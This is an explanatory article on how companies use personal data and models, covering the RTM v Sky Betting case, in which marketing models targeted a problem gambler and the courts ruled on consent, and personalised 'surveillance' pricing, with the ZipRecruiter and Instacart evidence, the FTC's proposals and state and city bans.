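Suppose 3,000 of a company's 100,000 customers have a gambling problem, and the model rates 30% of them as high value, compared with 5% of everyone else. The high-value list then has 5,750 names, and 900 of them, or about 16%, are problem gamblers. This is a lift of 5.2 over their 3% share of all customers, even though the model does not use addiction as a variable. Sky Betting's witnesses accepted that some of its most attractive customers might also be those most at risk. The ICO reprimanded Sky Betting in September 2024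 for using advertising cookies without consent, but found no evidence that it had deliberately targeted vulnerable gamblers.

In this example, 84% of the people on the list don't have a gambling problem, so the company could fairly say that "high value" is not a diagnosis. But it can do harm without diagnosing anyone, just by sending everyone on the list more offers.

The offers also change the data. A customer who responds to a bonus places more bets, which raises his score and brings him more bonuses. The judge called this "something of a continuous feedback loop".

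Better marketing methods could make the problem worse. If a betting company targeted customers by uplift, the extra sales an ad causes, it would favour people who find offers hard to ignore, and these may include people trying to stop gambling.

Staff can also keep customers gambling. The Wall Street Journal's *A Psychiatrist Tried to Quit Gambling. Betting Apps Kept Her Hooked* (2025) describes an American woman who exchanged dozens of emails and texts over four months with a "VIP host" at the betting company DraftKings. DraftKings and other companies gave her tens of thousands of dollars in credits, which kept her playing long after she wanted to quit.

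### The alarm that RTM never set off

Sky Betting also used its data to find customers at risk and stop marketing to them, which it called marketing suppression. Its systems never rated RTM's risk high enough to stop the marketing. The judge found that the company had set the financial triggers "beyond the realistically possible reach of a man of the claimant's modest means".

If a trigger is £5,000 of losses in a month, for example, a man who takes home £1,800 a month could lose his whole wage and another £1,000 in borrowed money without coming near it. A trigger set as a share of income would catch him, but the company would have to know his income. Estimates of income are often wrong, as in Kroger's file on Hazem Salem, and asking for payslips is intrusive.

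Sky Betting suspended RTM's account on safer-gambling grounds in late 2018 or early 2019, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1428* (2026). The company had been marketing to him for well over a year by then.

### How well models detect gambling problems

Sky Betting has not published the accuracy of its risk model, but researchers have tested similar ones. In *Using machine learning to retrospectively predict self-reported gambling problems in Quebec* (2023), Murch and colleagues studied 9,145 customers of a gambling site owned by the provincial government. The customers answered a standard questionnaire about gambling problems and shared a year of account data. A random forest identified those in the highest risk category with an AUC of about 0.83. Its most important predictors included how often people bet, how much their betting varied and how often they returned to the site.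 Much of the same data would probably be useful in a marketing model, because the two models differ mainly in the outcome they are trained to predict.

If scores follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches 60% of the problem gamblers would also flag about 14% of other customers. With a base rate of 3%, only about 12% of the flagged customers would have a problem. That is precise enough for switching off marketing emails, since a customer flagged by mistake loses only some offers, but much too imprecise for closing accounts. The model also uses data from only one site, so it can miss someone who spreads his losses across five sites.

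A gambling company loses a little revenue when it wrongly flags a customer as addicted, and a correct flag may end its marketing to one of its most profitable customers. It therefore has a commercial reason to set a high threshold for flagging customers.

Gambling companies don't always act on even clear warnings. In November 2021, Sky Betting sent an offer of free spins to about 41,000 customers who had formally barred themselves from gambling with it, and to about 249,000 who had opted out of marketing. Britain's Gambling Commission fined it £1.17 million in 2022. A year later, William Hill agreed to pay £19.2 million for failings that included letting a new customer spend £23,000 in 20 minutes without any checks. The regulator chose which cases to pursue, so these examples don't show how often operators ignore warnings.

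Since February 2023, the Commission has required operators to stop marketing to customers who show strong indicators of harm, and to withhold new bonuses from them. Each operator defines those indicators in its own procedures. Since February 2025, operators must also check public records for signs such as bankruptcy when a customer's net deposits exceed £150 in a month. A man of modest means could easily exceed that amount, but someone can be deeply in debt for years before the debt appears in a public record.

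### What RTM clicked

Under British law, a company generally needs consent to place marketing cookies and send marketing emails. The consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the company has to prove it.

When RTM activated his account in April 2017, he clicked "accept and close" on a cookie banner without opening the policy it linked to. He received no direct marketing until 28 July. Sky Betting's records showed that he had opted in two days earlier, which he did not remember doing.

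In April 2018, shortly before the GDPR took effect, the company asked its customers to consent again. According to its records, RTM scrolled through new terms and ticked two boxes to confirm that he had read and accepted them, then did the same for a privacy notice. He then chose to "continue with my current preferences", which meant that the marketing would continue. He told the court that he had not read the notice and would have ticked the boxes only to make the request go away.

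### Why the High Court found this was not enough

Mrs Justice Collins Rice, the trial judge, accepted that RTM's actions indicated consent, but she went on to consider whether he had really understood and wanted what he was agreeing to and, if not, whether he had freely chosen to agree without finding out. She also considered whether the company's evidence was good enough to show either.

The second of these matters most, because hardly anyone reads privacy notices. The judge thought the law could usually hold people to a click they hadn't thought about, since they chose to ignore the notice. She found that RTM's clicks were different because they came from the same craving that he could not control. He saw the boxes as an obstacle to his next bet. She also noted that Sky Betting could let its customers gamble without marketing to them.

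The judge described the decision as possibly "a fine balance". She thought the 2018 process was a reasonably robust basis for assuming that most customers who ticked the boxes had made a real choice. The UK Human Rights Blog's *Gambling with Consent* (2025) points out that she confined the ruling to RTM's circumstances and that period, and acknowledged that the industry had since changed its practices. RTM's lawyers said that gambling companies might have illegally profiled tens of thousands of vulnerable customers, but the judge made no such finding. Another addict would have had to prove his own state of mind and might have lost.

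### Why the Court of Appeal disagreed

Sky Betting said it fundamentally disagreed with the judgment and had improved its controls over the previous six years. On appeal, it argued that RTM had never claimed his addiction made his consent invalid, so the company had not had a fair chance to answer the point. It also argued that no company could design a system to meet the judge's standard, because a company can't know what is in the mind of a customer using its website.

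The Court of Appeal accepted both arguments. It held that consent depends on what a person communicates and on the conditions in which the company asks, such as whether the information is clear and whether customers can refuse. The person's private thoughts are irrelevant. Otherwise, Lord Justice Warby wrote, a company could break the law because of something it had no way of knowing, such as a blackmailer forcing the customer to click. Sellers of alcohol would face the same risk as betting companies.

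The court went further than Sky Betting had asked. The company and the ICO, which joined the case to assist the court, had both suggested that consent might be invalid if a company knew or should have known a customer was addicted. The court rejected this too, partly because judges would then have to investigate two states of mind instead of one.

The argument about unknowable facts is convincing for a shop that sees a customer once, but weaker for a company that holds 500 pieces of data on each customer and already runs a model to look for gambling problems. Warby suggested dealing with such knowledge under the GDPR's separate requirement that companies use personal data fairly. It might be unfair to market to someone when the company knew or should have known that he could not choose freely.

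Sky Betting accepted that it could not use its commercial interests to justify marketing to someone it "should have known" was a problem gambler. This wording matters because, if only actual knowledge counted, a company would be safer with a poor detection model than with a good one.

The appeal court also corrected the trial judge's finding that Sky Betting used cookies to personalise its direct marketing to RTM. The evidence was that it used them for ads on social media and other websites, so stricter rules on cookies would have done little to stop the emails. RTM could have used his right to object to direct marketing, but to do so an addict must decide to turn down offers he may crave.

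### What the courts have still to decide

On 28 September 2026, the UK Supreme Court gave RTM permission to appeal on some of his points. The court's *Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)* (2026) lists three issues, including whether consent has a subjective element, but does not specify which the court will hear. RTM's claim that Sky Betting used his data unfairly also remains undecided.

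So does his argument that the data revealed an addiction and were therefore special category data. Easylife's script included questions about arthritis, which made the company's inference easy to prove. Sky Betting's marketing models predicted spending and didn't need to infer anything about customers' health. Flagging probable addicts is much closer to a health inference, so a strict reading of the law could restrict a model used to protect customers more than one used to send them bonuses.

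Even if RTM wins on liability, he may not recover much of what he lost. 5 Essex Chambers' *Consent, gambling addiction, and the importance of the individual facts* (2025) notes that causation is often a problem in gambling claims. RTM would have to show that the marketing made him gamble more, and he was already gambling before the emails began. Even a randomised test of the emails would measure only their average effect on customers' losses, which is probably smaller than their effect on an addict's losses.

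## Prices set from personal data

Sky Betting used data about its customers to decide who got offers. Sellers can also use such data to charge people different prices for the same thing at the same time. This is personalised pricing, which critics call surveillance pricing. A field experiment has shown that it can raise profits considerably, but there is little public evidence of how many retailers do it.

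### Four reasons for different prices

Two people can see different prices for the same thing without the seller knowing anything about either of them.

| Practice | Example | What decides the price |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic pricing | A taxi ride costs more on a rainy Friday evening | Supply and demand at that moment |
| Random price test | Some shoppers see eggs at $3.99 and others at $4.39 | Chance |
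| Targeted discount | A shop emails a $20 coupon to customers who have stopped buying | Data about the customer, used to choose who gets the coupon |
| Personalised pricing | An app quotes one customer $60 and another $40 | Data about the customer, used to set the price |

Dynamic prices change over time but are the same for everyone at any moment, as the retail analyst Neil Saunders explains in Marketplace's *Why bans on surveillance pricing are gaining traction* (2026). A traveller who sees a fare rise between two visits to an airline's site can't tell whether the airline has recognised her or has just sold more seats. If a friend sees a different fare at the same moment, dynamic pricing can't explain the difference, but a random price test could.

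Prices that depend on a phone's location are harder to classify, because everyone standing in the same spot may see the same price, but the app needs each customer's location to set it. Kim (2026), in *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data*, reports that a 55-inch television cost $499 in Target's app inside a store and $599 in the car park. Smalley (2026), in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*, describes the opposite pattern in a California lawsuit that Target settled for $5 million in 2022, with higher prices inside the store. Higher prices inside the store make more commercial sense, because a customer who has reached the shelf is less likely to go elsewhere.

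Targeted discounts can have the same effect as personalised prices. A shop that lists an item at $60 and sends half its customers a $20 coupon charges the same two prices as a shop that quotes $60 to some people and $40 to others. Much of the argument about bans concerns this overlap.

### Estimating what someone will pay

A person's willingness to pay is the highest price they would pay for a product. A seller can't observe it directly, since a purchase at $50 shows only that the buyer would pay at least $50. *Protecting Consumers Against Personalized Pricing* (2020) explains that sellers estimate it from behavioural data and set prices accordingly.

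The seller estimates how sensitive a customer is to price from how similar customers responded to different prices. The estimate is more reliable if those prices were set at random, because sales also attract bargain hunters, who would make customers in general look more sensitive to price than they are.

Suppose an online shop sells a coffee grinder that costs it $20 to supply. It shows each visitor one of three prices at random and separates the results by whether the visitor has bought premium coffee beans.

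| Price | Bean buyers who buy, per 100 | Profit | Others who buy, per 100 | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | 20 | $400 | 16 | $320 |
| $50 | 18 | $540 | 8 | $240 |
| $60 | 15 | $600 | 2 | $80 |

If the two groups are equally large and everyone pays the same, the best price is $50, which earns $780 from 200 visitors. Charging bean buyers $60 and the others $40 earns $920, or 18% more. A visitor who was never in the test gets one of these prices as soon as the shop sees what coffee she buys.

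Compared with a single price of $50, 15 bean buyers pay $10 more and three others go without a grinder. Among the remaining visitors, eight save $10 and another eight buy a grinder only because it is below $50. Half of all visitors see a lower price, but 18 of the 26 people who would have bought at $50 see a higher one, so the share of customers who gain depends on which group is counted.

Economists measure the effect on customers by consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers are willing to pay and what they pay. If willingness to pay is spread evenly between the tested prices, the bean buyers lose $165 of surplus and the others gain $120. Customers lose $45 overall, while the shop gains $140.

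With many columns of data, the seller can use logistic regression and let the effect of price vary between customers:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = β₀ + β₁x − (γ₀ + γ₁x) × price

Here p is the probability of buying, and x is 1 for bean buyers and 0 for others. If γ₁ is negative, a higher price deters bean buyers less than it deters others. For each customer, the seller then picks the price that maximizes (price − cost) × p.

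A woman who buys premium beans only as presents is also quoted $60, so she either pays $10 more or doesn't buy. The risk of losing the sale discourages the shop from quoting too much, but it doesn't help people who pay the higher price anyway.

In the extreme case, called perfect price discrimination, each customer pays the most they are willing to pay. *Regulatory Instruments for Fair Personalized Pricing* (2022) notes that consumer surplus is then zero and the seller's gain is as large as possible. It also cites a 2015 proof that someone who knew the distribution of willingness to pay could group customers to maximise any weighted mix of consumer surplus and revenue. Some groupings would therefore favour customers, but the seller normally chooses the groups.

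### A field experiment at ZipRecruiter

The best-known test with real customers is in Dubé and Misra's *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2023). They worked with ZipRecruiter, a recruitment website that charges employers. In the first experiment, the company offered customers random prices, and the economists used the responses to train a model of demand. They then checked the model's predictions in a second field experiment, the equivalent of a held-out test.

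The first experiment showed that ZipRecruiter had been charging too little to maximise its profit. Charging everyone the most profitable single price would raise profit by 55%. Personalised prices would raise it by a further 19%, to 86% above the original level. Well over half of the total gain would therefore come from raising the single price, which requires no data about individuals.

Personalised pricing reduced total consumer surplus, but more than 60% of customers benefited. Chicago Booth's *Is a Fair Price the Same Price for All?* describes the reduction as slight. As in the coffee example, total surplus can fall when most customers benefit, because those who pay more can lose more in total than the others gain. Dubé and Misra add that consumer welfare may rise under some measures that give extra weight to equality.

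The CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, explains that the 60% figure counts customers who would have paid less than under a single profit-maximising price. That price was higher than the one ZipRecruiter had been charging, so a customer could count as a winner and still pay more than before. For example, if the coffee shop had charged everyone $40 before its experiment, the "winners" would pay the same as before and bean buyers would pay $20 more.

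The customers were also businesses buying a subscription. The study is good evidence that personalised pricing can be profitable, but it doesn't show how poor households would fare if supermarkets adopted it.

### The Instacart investigation

In December 2025, Consumer Reports, Groundwork Collaborative and More Perfect Union published an investigation of Instacart, an American grocery delivery company. *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* (James, 2026) reports that the groups recruited 437 volunteers to fill identical baskets at the same time, and analysed the results from 193 of them. About three quarters of the items appeared at more than one price. Prices for a single item differed by as much as 23%, and basket totals varied by about 7% on average.

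Everyone shopped at the same time, so changes in demand can't explain the price differences. But the investigators did not show that Instacart had used personal data. The company said it had randomly assigned customers to price groups in "limited, short-term" tests, and that it did not use personal, demographic or individual behavioural information to set item prices online. The results fit this explanation. To show personalisation, investigators would need to find that prices depended on something about the shoppers, for example by repeatedly comparing accounts that differed only in their past purchases.

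The price gaps could add about $1,200 a year to a family of four's grocery bill, according to the NYC Food Policy Center's *New York Takes On Surveillance and Dynamic Pricing*. If that estimate applies the 7% average to a year's groceries, it assumes that the family spends about $17,000, buys everything through Instacart and always gets the higher prices. If Instacart assigned shoppers to new groups at random for each test, a family would get the lower prices about as often as the higher ones, and most of the difference would cancel out.

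Random price tests produce the data needed to train a model for personalised pricing. Dubé and Misra's first experiment was also a random price test. A company that records which customers accepted the higher prices can later look for what those customers have in common. There is no evidence that Instacart did this.

Instacart said that ten retailers were using its Eversight pricing software, but did not name them. The investigators found price experiments at stores including Safeway, Target, Costco and Kroger. Target said it had no business relationship with Instacart and did not share prices with it directly. Instacart said its tests at Target had ended. According to a later Consumer Reports update, Instacart stopped offering the technology that had allowed the same item at Target or Costco to have different prices at the same time.

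Customers seem to dislike even random price differences. In a survey of 2,240 American adults in September 2025, 72% of those who had used Instacart in the previous year did not want it to charge people different prices for any reason.

On 18 December 2025, Instacart also agreed to pay $60 million in refunds to settle a lawsuit by the FTC, the consumer protection regulator that had sued CompuCredit. The Instacart lawsuit concerned other allegedly deceptive tactics, and the settlement does not address whether the price tests were lawful.

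### What the FTC learned from pricing consultants

The FTC began studying personalised pricing in July 2024, when it ordered eight companies that supply pricing tools or advice to explain their methods. The companies included Mastercard, JPMorgan Chase and McKinsey. The FTC published initial findings in January 2025. *FTC moves to make retailers disclose use of 'personalized pricing'* (Hong, 2026) reports that these companies could use data ranging from a shopper's precise location to her mouse movements to help retailers tailor prices or promotions. The companies had worked with at least 250 clients.

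*FTC proposal would require retailers to be transparent about personalized pricing* (Durbin, 2026) describes a hypothetical shopper whom a retailer has profiled as a new parent. The retailer might show her more expensive baby thermometers on the first page of her search results. This could raise what she spends even if each thermometer costs the same for everyone, and a law that covers only the price of each product would not cover this practice.

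The findings showed what the tools could do, but not how often retailers used them to charge people different prices. Lina Khan, who then chaired the FTC, released the findings days before leaving. Her successor, Andrew Ferguson, had supported the study but objected to the release, and he later closed the study. The FTC now says it "learned nothing about actual pricing decisions" from the study (Smalley, 2026, *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay*). The new leadership's judgment of its predecessor's work is harsh, but consultants are a poor source of information about what their clients finally charged.

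### The FTC's proposed policy

On 19 August 2026, the FTC published its *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing*, a draft of how it would apply existing law. The FTC acknowledges that Congress has not given it the power to ban personalised pricing outright, and relies instead on the general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Under the draft, if customers reasonably expect everyone to see the same price, a company that personalises it should clearly disclose that it does so, on what basis, and with what types of data. Telling someone only that a price was "specially selected" would probably be misleading.

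The draft gives examples of undisclosed pricing that would raise concerns:

- a food delivery company charges more to people who seem unable to leave home
- a grocer charges more for milk because several children live in the household
- a hotel charges more to someone travelling to a funeral
- a ride-hailing company charges more to someone without a competitor's app, or to someone with a medical emergency
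- a shop charges a recent victim of crime more for a security camera
- a retailer's website charges more to someone who is already in its store or car park

In most of these examples, the customer will pay more because she has an urgent need or lacks alternatives, whether or not she is rich. As with the "high value" gamblers, a model could identify these customers without detecting why they will pay more.

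The FTC's main argument for disclosure is that customers who know about personalised pricing could browse privately or shop elsewhere. This argument is strongest for shoppers with time to compare prices. Someone who needs a ride to hospital would gain little from a notice. The draft leaves open whether some personalised prices are unfair even when fully disclosed.

In its summary of the economics, the FTC also says that personalised pricing probably raises profits, helps some customers and harms others, and becomes less likely to benefit customers as it grows more sophisticated. Competition limits how much a company can charge, but one paper the FTC cites found that customers can be worse off when only some companies personalise prices than when all or none do.

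The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the statement would not be a binding rule, so the FTC could not recover money from a company just for violating it. The House Oversight Committee (2026) supported the proposal. It had opened its own inquiry in March with letters to companies including Instacart and Uber. Public comments closed on 18 September.

### Orders to nine companies

On 28 October, the FTC (2026) announced that it had ordered nine companies to explain how they set prices. The companies are the airlines Delta, United and JetBlue, the ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft, the delivery companies DoorDash and Instacart, and the retailers Target and Walmart. The FTC wants to know whether prices vary with personal data or loyalty scheme membership.

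It is also asking ride-hailing and delivery companies how they set workers' pay. A company could use a driver's record of accepting poorly paid jobs to estimate the lowest pay the driver will accept, in the same way that a seller estimates the most a customer will pay.

The orders are for a study and do not accuse any company of breaking the law. Each company has 45 days to reply, so the answers are due around mid-December. They should be more informative than the consultants' evidence, because these companies know what they charged and to whom.

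### How common personalised pricing is

Saunders told Marketplace in November 2026 that he did not think personalised pricing was very widespread among mainstream retailers, although it was becoming more common because AI makes it easier. The FTC's draft says its extent is not well understood. Many of the companies suspected of using it, including Kroger, deny doing so.

Most of the public evidence consists of individual cases. In 2025, a San Francisco news outlet found that hotel booking sites quoted higher prices for the same New York rooms when its reporter's browser appeared to be in San Francisco rather than Phoenix. This is evidence that prices vary by region, but not that they vary by person. The New York City Council cited a whistleblower who said that a large ride-hailing company charged people more when their phone batteries were low. This would be a clear case of personalised pricing,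 but it is one person's allegation.

Evidence may be lacking partly because the practice is hard to detect online, where shoppers can't see each other's screens. In a physical shop, everyone can see the price on the shelf. A grocery trade group told senators that electronic shelf labels don't automatically change prices for individual shoppers. The Retail Industry Leaders Association argues that retailers don't use personal data to raise prices, because they would lose customers' loyalty. That deterrent is much weaker if customers don't find out.

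### Disclosure or a ban

New York State's first step was to require disclosure. Under a law signed in May 2025, a company that uses an algorithm and personal data to set a price must display the sentence "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data", according to Digital Policy Alert's *New York Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act*. People might read such a short sentence, but it omits which data the company used and whether the price went up or down, so it gives less information than the FTC's draft would require.

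In June 2026, the state's legislature went further and passed the One Fair Price Act, which would ban the practice with some exceptions. Loeb & Loeb's *One Fair Price Act* (2026) explains that companies could still offer loyalty rewards and discounts for groups such as veterans or teachers, as long as the discounts were available to everyone who met published criteria and were not based on surveillance of an individual. The act would also exempt insurance and some credit decisions, where prices normally depend on a person's risk. In mid-November, Governor Kathy Hochul had still not signed the bill, and supporters feared she might weaken it.

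New York City's council passed its own ban on 12 November by 44 votes to 5. The ban would cover prices, online and in shops, set wholly or partly by an algorithm that uses personal data to charge customers differently. Genuine discounts would remain legal, and the city could fine a company up to $1,000 for each violation. Mayor Zohran Mamdani welcomed the vote, but on 4 December intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 891* (2026) still listed the bill as awaiting his signature.

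This ban applies only to prices set using personal data, so it would not have covered Instacart's tests if the company's account of them is correct. It could cover prices in Target's app that depended on a customer's location.

Seattle enacted a similar ban in October. Maryland, Connecticut and New Jersey have passed laws against personalised pricing of groceries. New Jersey's law, which Governor Mikie Sherrill signed on 23 July, also covers other necessities, according to the New Jersey Globe's *Sherrill signs law banning 'surveillance pricing' on groceries* (2026). California's legislature was still considering a ban in August. In June, the Electronic Frontier Foundation had backed the bill in Schwartz's (2026) *Yes to California's Bill to Ban Surveillance Pricing*.

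### Loyalty discounts and the case for bans

Retailers object to bans mainly because bans could end discounts people like. The National Retail Federation says loyalty schemes use personal data to offer each shopper relevant savings. The Partnership for New York City, a business group, warns in its *Partnership Testimony on Surveillance Pricing* that companies would drop even lawful discounts to avoid legal risk, and that small businesses would suffer most. It also objects to complying with separate city and state laws.

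The CCIA adds an argument about fairness. Customers who respond most to price often have low incomes, so a seller that personalises prices will tend to charge them less. In the coffee example, the people who pay $40 would be poorer than those who pay $60. A ban would return the shop to a single price of $50, and half of the people who would have bought at $40 would go without.

Supporters of bans reply that customers used to benefit from being anonymous when a shop set its price. George Slover of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, told Smalley that people find it "viscerally offensive" for a seller to size them up. Consumer Reports prefers a ban to the FTC's approach because disclosure could leave people reading detailed notices while they shop. A ban also spares them from guessing which of their habits affect the price.

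Both sides have plausible cases, because a high willingness to pay may come from wealth or from need. A rich customer may not bother to compare prices, and a parent with a sick child and no car cannot compare them. A seller that trains its model only to maximise profit has no reason to distinguish between the two. The retailers' argument is therefore most convincing where income explains most of the difference in what people will pay, and it is likely to fail in cases like the FTC's examples.

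If a law banned surcharges but allowed discounts, a shop could still charge some people more by raising its list price and giving coupons to everyone except those it expects to pay in full. The One Fair Price Act addresses this by requiring the same discount for everyone who meets the published conditions. A discount for all teachers would qualify, but coupons that a shop sends only to women it predicts are pregnant probably would not, even if the women were glad to have them.
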